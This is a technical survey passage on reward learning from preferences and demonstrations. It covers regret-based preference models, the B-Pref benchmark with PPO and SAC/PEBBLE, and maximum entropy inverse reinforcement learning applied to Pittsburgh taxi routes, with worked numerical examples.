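When the researchers split the preferences into sets of about 18 to 90, the regret model produced near-optimal policies more often than the summed-reward model. With about 180 or more preferences per set, both models always did. The researchers had collected part of the data specifically to help the summed-reward model, which had done worse than random behaviour without it.

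They also proved that unlimited preferences generated by regret always determine the best policies, while preferences generated by summed reward sometimes do not. In one example, a safe action gives 0 and a gamble gives either −10 or a prize with equal probability. The gamble is worth taking only if the prize exceeds 10. But someone who always prefers the higher reward will rank the prize above 0 and 0 above −10 whether the prize is 9 or 11, so their preferences don't show whether to gamble. Some inconsistency helps if people's answers are noisy as Bradley-Terry assumes, because the frequency of their choices then shows how far apart the rewards are.

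Using regret means assuming that people can recognise optimal behaviour, which is doubtful in a difficult game. Regret also takes a lot of computation, because V\* depends on the reward function being learned and changes with every update. The researchers avoided solving the task again each time by approximating V\* from a set of policies prepared in advance, and they assumed that the reward was linear in known features.

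*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation of how the 2017 method could work even if people do not add up rewards. If people judge by regret and a program fits the summed-reward formula to their answers, the program learns the optimal advantage, which is minus the regret of each step. In the corridor, these values are the rewards produced in section 1 by shaping the true reward with the best return available from each state. The program has therefore learned a function that differs from the true reward but has the same optimal policy. In simulations with synthetic regret-based labels, agents learned faster from this function than from the true reward.

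This would also account for Enduro, where people rewarded the agent for approaching a car, before the game gave any reward. The Atari instructions told contractors to judge only what happened in the clip and to ignore how the agent had got there. That should have pushed them towards adding up rewards, but they still seem to have favoured progress.

The undetermined constant remains a problem. If the learned values are slightly too high, an agent can collect reward forever by going round in a loop, and if they are too low, it may rush to end the episode. Knox and colleagues compared treating the learned function as a reward with choosing the action that has the highest learned value. The two methods gave different returns in only 75 of 1,080 runs, and in 73 of those the sign of the best loop's total reward correctly predicted which would do better. Adding clips that continue past the end of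 an episode brought the values closer to the right level but did not remove the bias.

### Annotators who disagree

Both models of preference assume that all the answers come from the same reward function. Large datasets come from many people, and one may care about a robot's speed while another cares about its balance. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrefMoE*, replaced the single reward model with four "expert" networks. A small routing network takes the whole clip as input and assigns each expert a weight, and the reward for each step is the weighted average of their outputs. Training uses the usual Bradley-Terry loss, plus a term that keeps one expert from dominating the average.

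They tested *PrefMoE* on fixed datasets without collecting new rollouts. The labels for the walking robots and mazes came from 100 annotators, and those for the robot arm from 10. They compared it with a model that scores each step separately, a version of *RIME* that filters out suspicious labels, and PrefMMT, which reads a clip as a sequence and is identical to *PrefMoE* with a single expert. The table gives average policy performance, as normalised scores for the walking robots and mazes and as success rates for the robot arm.

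| Reward model | Walking robots (6 tasks) | Mazes (2 tasks) | Robot arm (5 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each step scored separately | 60.7 | 25.6 | 62.7% |
| *RIME*, adapted to fixed data | 67.3 | 30.8 | 62.5% |
| PrefMMT | 77.4 | 48.6 | 73.4% |
| *PrefMoE* | 84.3 | 55.0 | 74.6% |

Most of the improvement over the simplest model came from processing the clip as a sequence. The extra experts added about seven points on the walking robots and six on the mazes, but only about one on the robot arm, where PrefMMT did better on two of the five tasks.

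Yuan and colleagues have some evidence that the gain comes at least partly from handling disagreement, and not just from the extra parameters in four experts. With the number of comparisons held constant, *PrefMoE* and PrefMMT performed about equally on labels from 10 annotators, but *PrefMoE* pulled ahead as the pool grew to 100. *PrefMoE* was also more robust to errors, keeping 88% of its score when a script flipped an extra 30% of the labels, while PrefMMT kept 74%.

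The routing network, however, receives the clip but not the annotator's identity. If two annotators give opposite answers about the same pair, *PrefMoE* must predict the same probability for both. It can learn that balance matters more in some clips and speed in others, but not that one annotator always prefers speed. The policy is also trained on a single blended reward, which cannot fully match everyone's preferences when annotators disagree.

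### Which step earned the vote

A comparison constrains only the totals of two clips, but a policy learner normally uses the reward of each step. The segment labels in the last section left the same ambiguity. In *PAWS*, Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) follow the regret approach and learn an advantage for each step, but they use only the sum over a clip, so they don't need to divide the total among steps. The policy then imitates the recorded actions, weighting each one by exp(A/λ), where A is the clip's total advantage and λ controls how selective the imitation is. With λ = 1, an action from a clip with a total of 2 counts about 7.4 times as much as one from a clip with a total of 0.

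This method averaged a 78% success rate on ten simulated robot-arm tasks with 500 synthetic preferences. Weighting each action by its own predicted advantage gave 63% or 67%, depending on the network. The best competing method, Preference Transformer, reached 73.5%, and plain imitation of all the data reached 57%.

Taranovic and colleagues then trained the advantage model on clips of 64 steps and shortened the clips only for the policy update. Success fell from 78.2% with 64 steps to 64.3% with 8. The preferences were the same each time, so the drop must come from relying on finer divisions of the total. They also asked ten people for 50 comparisons on each of two tasks. *PAWS* reached 86% success at opening a door, nine points above the best alternative, but its two-point lead at pressing a button was well within the margin of error.

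The data suited the method because they came from four policies of different skill, so the actions within a clip tended to be about equally good. If a clip contains one excellent action among several bad ones, *PAWS* copies all of them with the same weight, and Taranovic and colleagues acknowledge that weighting individual steps would then be better. Because the policy only imitates recorded actions, these results also do not show how well PPO would perform with the same advantage model.

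### Labels from vision-language models

Several recent projects have replaced the human judge with a vision-language model, a neural network that takes images and text as input. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, used two such models, both small enough to fit on a single graphics card. Each model received two images of a robot and a written goal, and chose the image closer to the goal.

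Its accuracy was poor, ranging from 48% to 75% across seven tasks, when always choosing the same position would have scored 49.5%. One of the models labelled four of the tasks, and it picked the second image 81% to 94% of the time, although every pair appeared in both orders. Unlike the random errors that Christiano and colleagues allowed for, this bias does not average out when the question is repeated unless the order also changes.

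Müller and Kudenko therefore used the learned function as the potential in potential shaping, rather than as the reward itself. They added the resulting shaping term to a true reward of 1 for each step on which the task was complete. Potential shaping leaves the best policies unchanged (see section 1), so bad labels can slow learning but cannot change the goal. In their main comparison, shaping sped up learning on all five tasks, while adding the learned function directly to the reward interfered with learning on three of them.

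They also replaced the vision-language model with a script that gave a chosen share of correct answers. The policy learned faster than with the true reward alone once about 60% of the labels were correct, and it eventually learned the task even when every label was wrong. This tolerance of wrong labels depends on having a true reward that detects success. A backflip has no such reward, so the goal would have to come from the labels.

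## PPO and SAC as policy learners: the B-Pref benchmark

Reinforcement learning algorithms usually assume that the reward function stays the same throughout training. When comparisons keep arriving, the reward model keeps changing, so the policy learns from scores that may be different a few thousand steps later. The reinforcement learning run between two reward model updates is called the inner loop. The algorithm used in this loop affects both how well the policy does on the current reward model and which behaviour people see in the next batch of clips.

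### When the reward changes under the policy

Policy-gradient methods favour actions that turn out better than expected. PPO gets the expectation from a value network V(s), which learns to predict the return from state s under the current policy. For a single step, the difference from the expectation is

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

For the corridor agent from section 1 that steps left or right at random, the expected return is 6.47 from cell 1 and 7.91 from cell 2, so δ is 2.09 for stepping right from cell 2 and −2.09 for stepping left.

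Suppose a new version of the reward model gives 5 for reaching the goal instead of 10. The best policy is the same as before, but the value network still predicts the old returns. A step to the right now gives 5 − 7.91 = −2.91, while a step to the left still gives −2.09. Until the value network learns the new returns, an update based on these numbers pushes the agent away from the goal.

Changes of scale like this are common when a reward model learns from comparisons. Once the model ranks every pair correctly, further training tends to scale up its rewards, because multiplying them all by a constant greater than 1 reduces the Bradley-Terry loss. For example, a pair whose total rewards differ by 1 has a loss of 0.31, and tripling the rewards reduces that loss to 0.05.

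Reward normalisation corrects for this by tracking the mean and spread of the reward model's outputs and rescaling them, so the policy learner receives rewards of about the same size after every update. In the corridor example, this would undo the change from 10 to 5. Normalisation cannot help when the new reward model ranks behaviours differently from the old one, because the policy then has to unlearn some of what it learned.

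Christiano and colleagues used TRPO and A2C, which are on-policy algorithms. These algorithms learn only from rollouts of the current policy and then discard them, so no old reward labels remain in the training data. Lee, Smith and Abbeel explain in *PEBBLE* (2021) that this makes on-policy methods more robust to a changing reward, but that they need a lot of interaction with the environment.

### PPO's clipped objective

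PPO is also on-policy, but it makes several passes over each batch of rollouts before discarding it. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, note that doing this with an ordinary policy-gradient objective often produces destructively large updates. Their objective removes the incentive for such updates. For each action in the batch, let ρ be the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that collected the data, and let A be its estimated advantage, meaning how much better it was than expected. PPO maximises the average of

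min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where clip forces ρ into the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. Suppose ε is 0.2 and an action with an advantage of 2 goes from a probability of 0.4 to 0.6, so that ρ = 1.5. The unclipped term is 3 and the clipped term is 1.2 × 2 = 2.4, so the objective is 2.4. It would also be 2.4 at any other ratio above 1.2, and the policy gains nothing by making the action more likely still.

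The minimum matters when an update has moved the policy in the wrong direction. If the advantage is −2 and ρ is 1.5, the unclipped term is −3 and the clipped term is −2.4. The minimum is −3, so the gradient still lowers the probability of this bad action.

The advantage estimate combines the differences δ from several steps:

A = δ₀ + (γλ)δ₁ + (γλ)²δ₂ + …

For the direct walk to cell 3, with the original reward and the random policy's values, δ is 0.65 on the first step and 2.09 on the second. With λ = 0.9, the advantage of the first step is 0.65 + 0.81 × 2.09 = 2.34.

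A λ of 0 relies entirely on the value network's prediction for the next state, while a λ of 1 uses all the rewards that actually followed. This choice matters more when the reward changes. In the example where the goal reward fell to 5, the estimate with λ = 1 is −2.91 for stepping right from cell 2, but −5.00 on average for stepping left, because the later rewards have halved too. The order is correct again even though the value network is out of date. However, estimates from long runs of actual rewards are noisier.

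Schulman and colleagues compared objectives on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with clipping at ε = 0.2 and −0.39 without it. The best version that penalised policy change instead of clipping scored 0.74. The results show that clipping stabilises training, but the rewards were fixed, so they don't show how much it helps when the reward changes.

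PPO's objective can also include an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for unpredictable actions. A policy that chooses between two actions with equal probability has an entropy of 0.69, and one that picks the same action 99% of the time has an entropy of 0.06. Schulman and colleagues include the bonus to ensure enough exploration. With a learned reward, the bonus also gives some protection against early mistakes in the reward model. If the first reward model wrongly favours stepping left and the corridor agent soon does nothing else, no later clip will show the agent reaching the goal, so people will have no chance to correct the model.

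### Reusing old data with SAC and PEBBLE

Soft actor-critic (SAC), which Tuomas Haarnoja and colleagues published in 2018, is an off-policy algorithm, meaning that it can learn from data that earlier policies collected. It stores every step in a replay buffer and trains a network Q(s, a) to predict the return from taking action a in state s. Each update draws some stored steps at random and moves Q(s, a) towards

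r + γ[Q(s′, a′) − α log π(a′|s′)]

where a′ is an action that the current policy π would take in the next state. The term with α is an entropy bonus, since −log π is larger for less likely actions. SAC then adjusts the policy to favour actions with a high Q, while keeping some randomness.

SAC usually needs much less interaction with the environment than PPO because it can use each step many times. But each stored reward r came from whichever reward model was current when the step was collected. Suppose the buffer contains 1,000 copies of the step from cell 2 into cell 3. An early reward model gave 900 of them a reward of 0, and the current model gave the other 100 a reward of 10. The episode ends at cell 3, so the target is just r, and Q learns the average of 1.

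*PEBBLE* relabels the whole buffer after each update of the reward model, replacing every step's stored reward with the new model's output. All 1,000 copies then have a reward of 10. Relabelling takes some computation but needs no new rollouts or human answers. The Q network still has to learn the new values, but it no longer trains on contradictory data.

PEBBLE also has the agent explore before anyone judges its behaviour. A randomly initialised robot mostly twitches near its starting position, which gives people little to compare. Lee and colleagues therefore first train the policy on an "intrinsic" reward, equal to the logarithm of the distance from the current state to its k-th nearest neighbour among the stored states. The agent earns more reward for reaching states unlike those already stored, so it tries a range of movements, and the first comparisons cover more varied behaviour.

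### Teachers that make mistakes

To compare such methods, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark from four simulated tasks. In two of them a two-legged or four-legged robot has to walk, and in the others a robot arm has to press a button or sweep an object into a hole. A script answers every comparison. The usual script never makes a mistake, which is unrealistic, so Lee and colleagues wrote five variants, each with one human failing:

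| Teacher | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the clip with the higher total |
| Stoc | Picks at random, with Bradley-Terry probabilities |
| Mistake | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time |
| Skip | Refuses to answer if both clips are poor |
| Equal | Calls a tie if the totals are close |
| Myopic | Gives more weight to the end of a clip |

The Stoc teacher makes most of its errors on close pairs. It picks the worse clip 27% of the time when the two clips' total rewards differ by 1, and less than 1% of the time when they differ by 5. The Mistake teacher is as likely to get an obvious pair wrong as a close one. The Myopic teacher multiplies the reward by 0.9 for each step before the end of the clip, so in a 50-step clip the first step has 0.6% of the last step's weight.

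The thresholds for skipping and for ties are both 10% of the current policy's average reward over the length of a clip, so they rise as the policy improves. If the policy earns 500 over 1,000 steps, it averages 25 per 50-step clip, and the threshold is 2.5. Skip discards pairs in which both clips have a total reward below 2.5, and Equal declares a tie when the totals differ by less than 2.5.

The score is the ground-truth return of the policy trained on preferences, divided by the return of a policy trained directly on the ground-truth reward. A walking score of 0.9 means that the first policy reached 90% of the second's return. For the robot arm, the benchmark uses success rates.

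### PrefPPO against PEBBLE

Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE against PrefPPO, their version of the 2017 method with PPO in place of TRPO and A2C. Both methods used the same type of reward model, an ensemble of three networks with outputs bounded between −1 and 1. Both also used unsupervised exploration before training and chose clips on which the networks disagreed. PrefPPO had no entropy bonus, and its clip range of 0.4 was twice the 0.2 that worked best for Schulman and colleagues.

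PEBBLE did better on most of the tasks over ten runs each, with especially large gains on the robot arm. Since the two methods learn rewards in the same way, the difference must come from the policy learner and how it uses data. SAC may have found a better policy for the same reward, as it might with the true reward. It may also have reached useful states earlier, giving the teacher better clips to compare and so improving the reward model.

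Dividing by the ground-truth score separates these effects only partly, and only if each method is compared with its own policy learner. Suppose that SAC and PPO get returns of 900 and 600 on the true reward, while PEBBLE gets 810 and PrefPPO gets 540. Each method scores 90% relative to its own learner, so both lost the same share of their return by learning the reward. If SAC is the baseline for both, PrefPPO scores only 60%, and most of its shortfall comes from PPO. Lee and colleagues do not specify which baseline they used for PrefPPO. A cleaner test would freeze both reward models and train new policies on each with the same algorithm.

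Comparisons between teachers give clearer evidence about reward learning, because the policy learner stays the same. Both methods did fairly well with the Oracle, Equal and Skip teachers, but often did poorly with Mistake and Stoc. Christiano and colleagues had corrected for errors by assuming that 10% of answers were random. Lee and colleagues tried the same correction with PEBBLE on the two-legged robot, but it made little difference. Half of the random answers are right by chance, so the correction allows for only 5% wrong answers, while the Mistake teacher gets 10% wrong.

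On the four-legged robot, the Equal and Skip teachers produced better policies than the Oracle. A likely reason is that the Oracle must prefer one clip even when the two are almost identical. The loss treats that label the same as a label for two very different clips, so the reward model learns a difference that hardly exists. A teacher that can label two clips as equal avoids this. Many experiments with synthetic labels use only an Oracle, which may therefore be a less useful teacher than a person who can say "these are about the same".

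Choosing clips by the model's uncertainty also worked well on the four-legged robot, whereas the similar method of Christiano and colleagues gave mixed results. Uncertainty-based choice did better than random choice even though the Equal teacher judged more of the chosen pairs to be ties. Changing how the questions were spread over training had little effect on most tasks. The 2017 experiments showed that asking all the questions at the start can fail badly, but their exact timing seems to matter much less once they continue throughout training.

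### The loop in code

A tutorial for the open-source Python library imitation, imitation's *Learning a Reward Function using Preference Comparisons*, shows how these parts fit together. Its task is Pendulum, in which the agent swings a rod upright and holds it there. The true reward is a penalty, so the highest possible return is 0. Each round has four steps:

1. Run the current policy and cut its rollouts into segments of 100 steps. About 5% of the steps come from extra exploration.
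2. Pair the segments at random and have a script compare each pair using the true reward.
3. Fit the reward network to all the comparisons collected so far.
4. Train the policy with PPO on the network's outputs, then return to step 1.

The example uses 200 comparisons over six rounds, starting with 20 and then adding 51, 41, 34, 29 and 25. The reward network trains for 12 passes over the data in the first round, because it starts untrained, and for three in each later round. PPO uses a clip range of 0.1 and collects 2,048 steps per round, or 12,288 in total.

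By the end, the reward network's predictions matched 95.5% of the comparisons it had trained on. The policy's average return on the learned reward rose from 32.6 in the first round to 56.4 in the last, but its true return stayed at about −1,200. The two learned returns come from different versions of the reward network, so the rise does not show that the policy got better at maximizing the learned reward.

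The last part of the tutorial freezes the reward network, trains a new PPO policy on it and evaluates that policy on the true reward. The policy scores −1,348, with a standard error of 114. The tutorial keeps training short so that the demonstration runs quickly, and this score therefore does not show that the method fails on Pendulum. Comments in the code recommend 60 iterations instead of 5 for the reward model and 100,000 steps instead of 1,000 for the new policy.

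### Acrobatics with a drone

PPO remains in use for preference learning on robots. In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated quadrotor to fly continuous vertical loops from 1,000 synthetic comparisons. The ground truth was a hand-written reward for moving along a circle, with penalties for leaving its plane and for jerky commands. Standard Preference PPO reached 55.2% of the score that PPO got on this reward, and their modified method reached 88.4%.

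One of the three changes is to the loss, which now accounts for how much the five networks in the reward model disagree. If the mean total rewards for two clips are 3 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 1, the predicted chance of preferring the first clip is 76%. With standard deviations of 3, it falls to 59%.

They also add a random bonus to the policy's reward wherever the networks disagree, which encourages the drone to explore manoeuvres that the model has learned little about. Finally, before each round of reward training, they reset the network that did worst on the newest comparisons. The table shows the results as they added each change, with averages and standard deviations over three runs.

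| Method | Two-legged robot | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| PPO on the ground-truth reward | 931 ± 12 | 432 ± 191 |
| Preference PPO | 719 ± 9 | 239 ± 158 |
| + disagreement in the loss | 778 ± 66 | 281 ± 187 |
| + exploration bonus | 829 ± 56 | 154 ± 174 |
| + network resets (full method) | 815 ± 43 | 382 ± 81 |

Merk and colleagues conclude from both tasks that the new loss and the exploration bonus gave the largest individual gains. That fits the results for the walking robot but not the drone, whose score fell from 281 to 154 when they added the bonus and recovered only when they added the resets. With three runs and such large standard deviations, the drone results cannot reliably show which change helped. Even the overall gain from 55.2% to 88.4% is uncertain, because both percentages depend on a baseline of 432 that varied by 191.

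The scores are also somewhat inflated, because each run's score comes from its best policy at any point in training, and finding that policy requires the hidden reward. In a separate run with human labels, the annotator chose the final policy by watching it. This annotator had designed the reward by hand, yet agreed with it on only 60.7% of the pairs that were not ties. The resulting policy still flew the loops on a real 220-gram drone, as did the policy from standard Preference PPO, despite its much lower score in simulation.

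The drone also learned a vertical figure-of-eight from human labels, though nobody had written a reward for it. Together with the low agreement, this suggests that the simulation percentages measure how well each method recovers one engineer's reward formula, which may be quite different from how good the flying looks.

### Policy gradients without a reward model

One way to avoid the problems caused by a changing reward model is to do without a reward model. *SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) computes the policy gradient directly from comparisons of segments, and it also does without a value network.

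Their algorithm runs the current policy, cuts the rollouts into segments and collects several judgements of each pair. It then inverts the Bradley-Terry formula to convert the share of judgements favouring segment 1 into an estimated difference in return, D. If 40 of 50 judgements favour segment 1, D = ln(0.8 / 0.2) ≈ 1.39. The update makes the actions in segment 1 more likely and those in segment 2 less likely, in proportion to D. As in PPO, the loss clips the probability ratios, which discourages updates that move the policy far from the one that produced the segments.

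Segments rarely show everything that follows from an action. Assmus and colleagues therefore assume that people judge a segment by its rewards plus a guess at how well the current policy will do afterwards. Under this assumption, the gradient from segments matches the gradient from whole rollouts, apart from a constant factor. The assumption is less demanding than the regret model of Knox and colleagues, which assumes that people know what the best policy would do.

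Judgments of short segments depend heavily on people's guesses about what would happen next, while long segments give fewer comparisons for the same viewing time. In a test on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the best segment length increased with the amount of footage the judges could watch.

Assmus and colleagues compared SP3O with three other methods that have no reward model, using three simulated robots. With the longest rollouts, SP3O beat all three methods on every robot for at least one of the three segment lengths tested. The simulated judge probably helped, because it compared segments using the actual rewards that came after them in the rollout as well as the rewards within them. The study did not test SP3O against PPO with a learned reward, so the results do not show whether removing the reward model improves the policy.

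SP3O needs more answers than methods that learn a reward model. With rollouts of 1,000 steps and segments of 50, each update in the robot experiments used 900 pairs, with 50 answers per pair. Over 100 updates, that comes to 4.5 million answers, whereas Christiano and colleagues trained their simulated robots with 700 comparisons. A reward model can score millions of new steps after learning from a few hundred answers, but SP3O needs new answers whenever the policy changes. Assmus and colleagues accept that their method suits only tasks where feedback is easy to obtain, and suggest using rules or AI judges to provide it. They also suggest training a model to predict the preferences, though they note that this could bring back some of the problems of a reward model.

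## Learning from demonstrations: maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning on taxi routes

Scores and comparisons both require people to judge behaviour. A demonstration only records what an expert did, so the learner must infer which reward would make that behaviour sensible. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, stated the problem for an expert who acts optimally. The learner knows everything about the MDP except the reward, observes the expert's policy or some of its rollouts, and must find a reward function under which that policy is optimal.

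### Zero reward explains everything

The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) gives Ng and Russell's test for whether a reward function fits, in the case where each state has its own reward:

(P\* − P_a)(I − γP\*)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a

Here R lists the rewards of the states. P\* holds the probabilities of moving between states when the agent takes the expert's action, and P_a holds the corresponding probabilities for action a. The product (I − γP\*)⁻¹R is the return from each state under the expert's policy. The test therefore checks that the expert's action leads, on average, to states with at least as high a return as any other action does.

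A reward of zero everywhere fits any expert, even one who always walks into the wall, because every policy then returns 0 and none does better than the expert's. Several different nonzero rewards can also fit the same expert. In the corridor from section 1, always stepping right is optimal under a reward of 10 for reaching cell 3, a reward of 1 for reaching it, or a penalty of 1 on every step until the episode ends.

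Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy and added rules for choosing among the rewards that fit. They preferred a reward under which the expert's action beats the next best action by a wide margin. They also capped the size of the rewards, because multiplying them all by a constant could otherwise widen the margin without limit. Finally, they penalised large rewards so that most states would have a reward of zero. The test is linear in R, so a linear program can find the reward that best fits these rules. But the rules are heuristics, and the expert's behaviour gives no reason to think that the true reward has a wide margin or is zero in most states.

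### Matching the expert without finding the reward

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed how to perform as well as the expert without knowing the true reward. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state, such as whether a car is in the right lane or has just hit another car. A policy's feature totals are the discounted amounts of each feature that it collects on average, and its return is the sum of these totals under the same weights. A policy with the same feature totals as the expert therefore has the same return, whatever the weights are. If the totals differ, the returns differ by at most the distance between the two sets of totals, provided that the weight vector has length at most 1.

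Their algorithm repeatedly finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, then uses reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights. It stops when no weights give the expert a noticeable advantage. A person can pick one of the resulting policies, or the algorithm can mix them by choosing one at random at the start of each rollout.

Abbeel and Ng tested this on a 128 × 128 grid with a hidden reward that depended on which of 64 regions the agent was in. With only a few demonstrations, their policies came close to the expert's return. A program that copied the expert's action in familiar states and acted at random elsewhere needed far more demonstrations.

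They also demonstrated five driving styles in a simulator, for two minutes each. In the most careful style, the driver spent 60% of the time in the right lane and hit no one, and the learned policy did almost the same. In another style, the driver tried to hit other cars and spent 11.7% of the time in collisions, compared with 13.3% for the policy. The policy matched the driver's lane choice less closely in this style, spending 32% of the time in the middle lane compared with the driver's 47%.

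Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) pointed out in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that many different behaviours can match the same totals. Their companion paper, *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (2008), gives the example of a driver who covers 136.3 miles of interstate and crosses 12 bridges in a month. A poor model of this driver could match both totals by predicting that every trip avoids interstates and bridges except one, which goes in circles along the interstate.

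### The least committed answer

Ziebart and colleagues chose the distribution over routes that matches the expert's feature totals and has the highest entropy. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability, and equals −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of route i. The highest-entropy distribution gives some routes more probability than others only as much as the totals require. Driving in circles once a month has very low entropy, because one peculiar trip accounts for nearly all the interstate driving.

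The standard way to find this distribution is with Lagrange multipliers. Let fᵢ be the list of feature totals for route i. Each feature gets a multiplier θ for the constraint that its average must match the expert's, and a constant c takes care of the constraint that the probabilities add up to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to each pᵢ to zero gives

−log pᵢ − 1 + θ·fᵢ + c = 0

where θ·fᵢ means each total times its multiplier, added up. Solving for pᵢ gives

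pᵢ = exp(θ·fᵢ) / Z, with Z = Σⱼ exp(θ·fⱼ)

The multipliers θ act as reward weights, and θ·fᵢ is the reward of route i. Routes with equal rewards are equally likely, and a route whose reward is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as likely. The expert no longer has to be perfect, since a slightly worse route is less likely but still possible.

With only two routes, this is the Bradley-Terry formula that Christiano and colleagues used for comparisons. A demonstration is therefore a choice of one route over all the others the driver could have taken.

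To find the weights, the method maximises the average log probability of the demonstrated routes, which is θ·f̃ − log Z, where f̃ is the expert's average feature totals. The gradient is

f̃ − Σᵢ pᵢfᵢ

or the expert's totals minus the model's expected totals. If the expert uses more interstate than the model does, the weight on interstate miles goes up. When the gradient reaches zero, the totals match.

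### One update by hand

Suppose three routes lead from a station to a hotel, and the features are interstate miles and turns. A driver takes route A on 60% of trips, B on 30% and C on 10%. These trips average 1.5 interstate miles and 1.5 turns.

| | Interstate miles | Turns | Driver | Model at the start | After one update | Best fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 2 | 1 | 60% | 33.3% | 66.5% | 61.6% |
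| Route B | 1 | 2 | 30% | 33.3% | 24.5% | 26.8% |
| Route C | 0 | 3 | 10% | 33.3% | 9.0% | 11.6% |
| Average interstate miles | | | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.58 | 1.5 |
| Average turns | | | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.42 | 1.5 |

Both weights start at 0, so the model takes each route a third of the time and averages 1 interstate mile and 2 turns. The gradient is (1.5 − 1, 1.5 − 2) = (0.5, −0.5). With a step size of 1, these numbers become the new weights. Route A's reward is now 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, B's is −0.5 and C's is −1.5. Their exponentials are 1.65, 0.61 and 0.22, and dividing each by the sum of 2.48 gives the probabilities in the table. The model now uses slightly too much interstate, so the next gradient is (−0.08, 0.08), which moves both weights slightly back toward 0.

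The method matches only the two averages, so the best fit does not exactly reproduce the driver's 60%, 30% and 10%. Other distributions also match these averages, such as taking A and B half the time each, or A 75% of the time and C 25%. Their entropies are 0.69 and 0.56, compared with 0.90 for the best fit.

The reward is still ambiguous. Weights of 0.42 on interstate miles and −0.42 on turns give the best fit, but so do 0.83 and 0 (a driver who likes interstates and doesn't mind turns) and 0 and −0.83 (a driver who dislikes turns and doesn't care about interstates). The data cannot separate the two motives because, on these three routes, every extra interstate mile comes with one fewer turn. On another trip, the two drivers could choose very differently. If one route has two interstate miles and two turns and the other has neither, the driver who likes interstates takes the first route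 84% of the time, and the driver who dislikes turns takes it only 16% of the time.

More varied demonstrations can help identify the reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) studied experts who choose at random in roughly this way, and proved that demonstrations of the same reward in sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors, determine it up to a constant. Trips to many destinations provide some of that variety.

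### Why every update needs a full plan

The expert's totals f̃ stay fixed, but the model's expected totals change with the weights. To compute them, the method has to predict, at every update, how a driver with the current weights would behave. This is the forward problem, the ordinary task of going from a reward to behaviour. A preference comparison involves only two clips, whereas Z has a term for every possible route. A trip with 20 choices between two roads has 1,048,576 possible routes.

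Ziebart and colleagues avoided listing them. Their algorithm works backwards from the destination and gives each road segment a number Z(s), the sum of exp(reward) over all ways of finishing the trip from there. When each choice leads to a known next segment,

Z(s) = exp(reward of s) × Σ Z(next segment)

Routes that end the same way share most of the calculation. The probability of taking a turn is that turn's share of the sum. A forward pass starts at the origin and uses these probabilities to calculate how often the driver would use each segment. Multiplying these frequencies by the segments' features and adding the results gives the expected totals.

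The formula for route probabilities is exact only when actions have deterministic outcomes. For random environments, Ziebart and colleagues used an approximation that assumes chance has little effect on behaviour, and it can fail when chance has a larger effect.

### Twenty-five taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues collected GPS data from 25 Yellow Cab drivers over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours. They used software to match the readings to roads and split them into about 13,000 trips wherever a cab stayed still for long enough. They discarded about 30% of these as too short, too circular or too noisy, then trained on a fifth of the rest and kept the other 7,403 for testing.

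Their map had over 300,000 road segments, which served as states, and 900,000 possible moves between them. They described each route by 22 features, which counted the miles driven in each category of road type, speed and number of lanes, and the turns of each kind. The reward assigned a cost to each feature. They assumed that these costs did not depend on where the cab was going, so they could learn one set of costs from trips to different destinations.

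"Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning" compares its method with three others. One predicted the fastest route from road speeds and learned nothing from the drivers. Maximum margin planning looked for a reward function that scored the drivers' routes clearly above the alternatives, which works badly when drivers are inconsistent. The third, an action-based model, gave each turn a probability that rises exponentially with the best return available after it.

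The action-based model resembles maximum entropy but can give equally good routes different probabilities. Suppose three equally good routes lead to a destination, and two of them share their first road. The action-based model splits its probability evenly at the first junction, so the separate route gets 50% and the other two get 25% each. Maximum entropy gives each route a third. The action-based probabilities can change for the return journey because the routes then branch in different places.

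The models received the start and end of each test trip and predicted the route between them:

| Model | Distance shared with the actual route | Trips with at least 90% shared | Average log probability of actual routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Action-based, most likely route | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action-based, cheapest route | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
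| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

Maximum entropy did best on every measure, and Ziebart and colleagues report that the differences are statistically significant. Most of its gain over the fastest route came from using learned costs at all, since the action-based model's costs already added more than five points of shared distance and maximum entropy added one more.

The gap in log probability looks larger, with maximum entropy giving the actual routes about 2.9 times as much probability on average. However, to save time, the researchers trained this model on a limited set of reasonably good routes instead of all possible ones. If they scored it on the same set, some of the gap may come from dividing the probability among fewer routes.

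*Navigate Like a Cabbie* used the same drivers but trained on 80% of the trips and added features for the time of day, traffic reports and individual road segments. The shared distance rose to 82.6%, and 61.0% of predictions matched at least 90% of the route. The fastest-route model scored 72.5%, almost the same as before, so the test trips were probably about as hard.

That paper also tested a model that learns the drivers' habits directly, by recording which way they usually turned at each junction on trips to a given area. Its routes matched the drivers' routes for only 62.5% of the distance, ten percentage points less than the fastest-route model. Most combinations of junction and destination have few or no recorded trips, so the model has little to copy. A penalty per mile of interstate, by contrast, applies across the whole map, including on roads that no driver in the data used.

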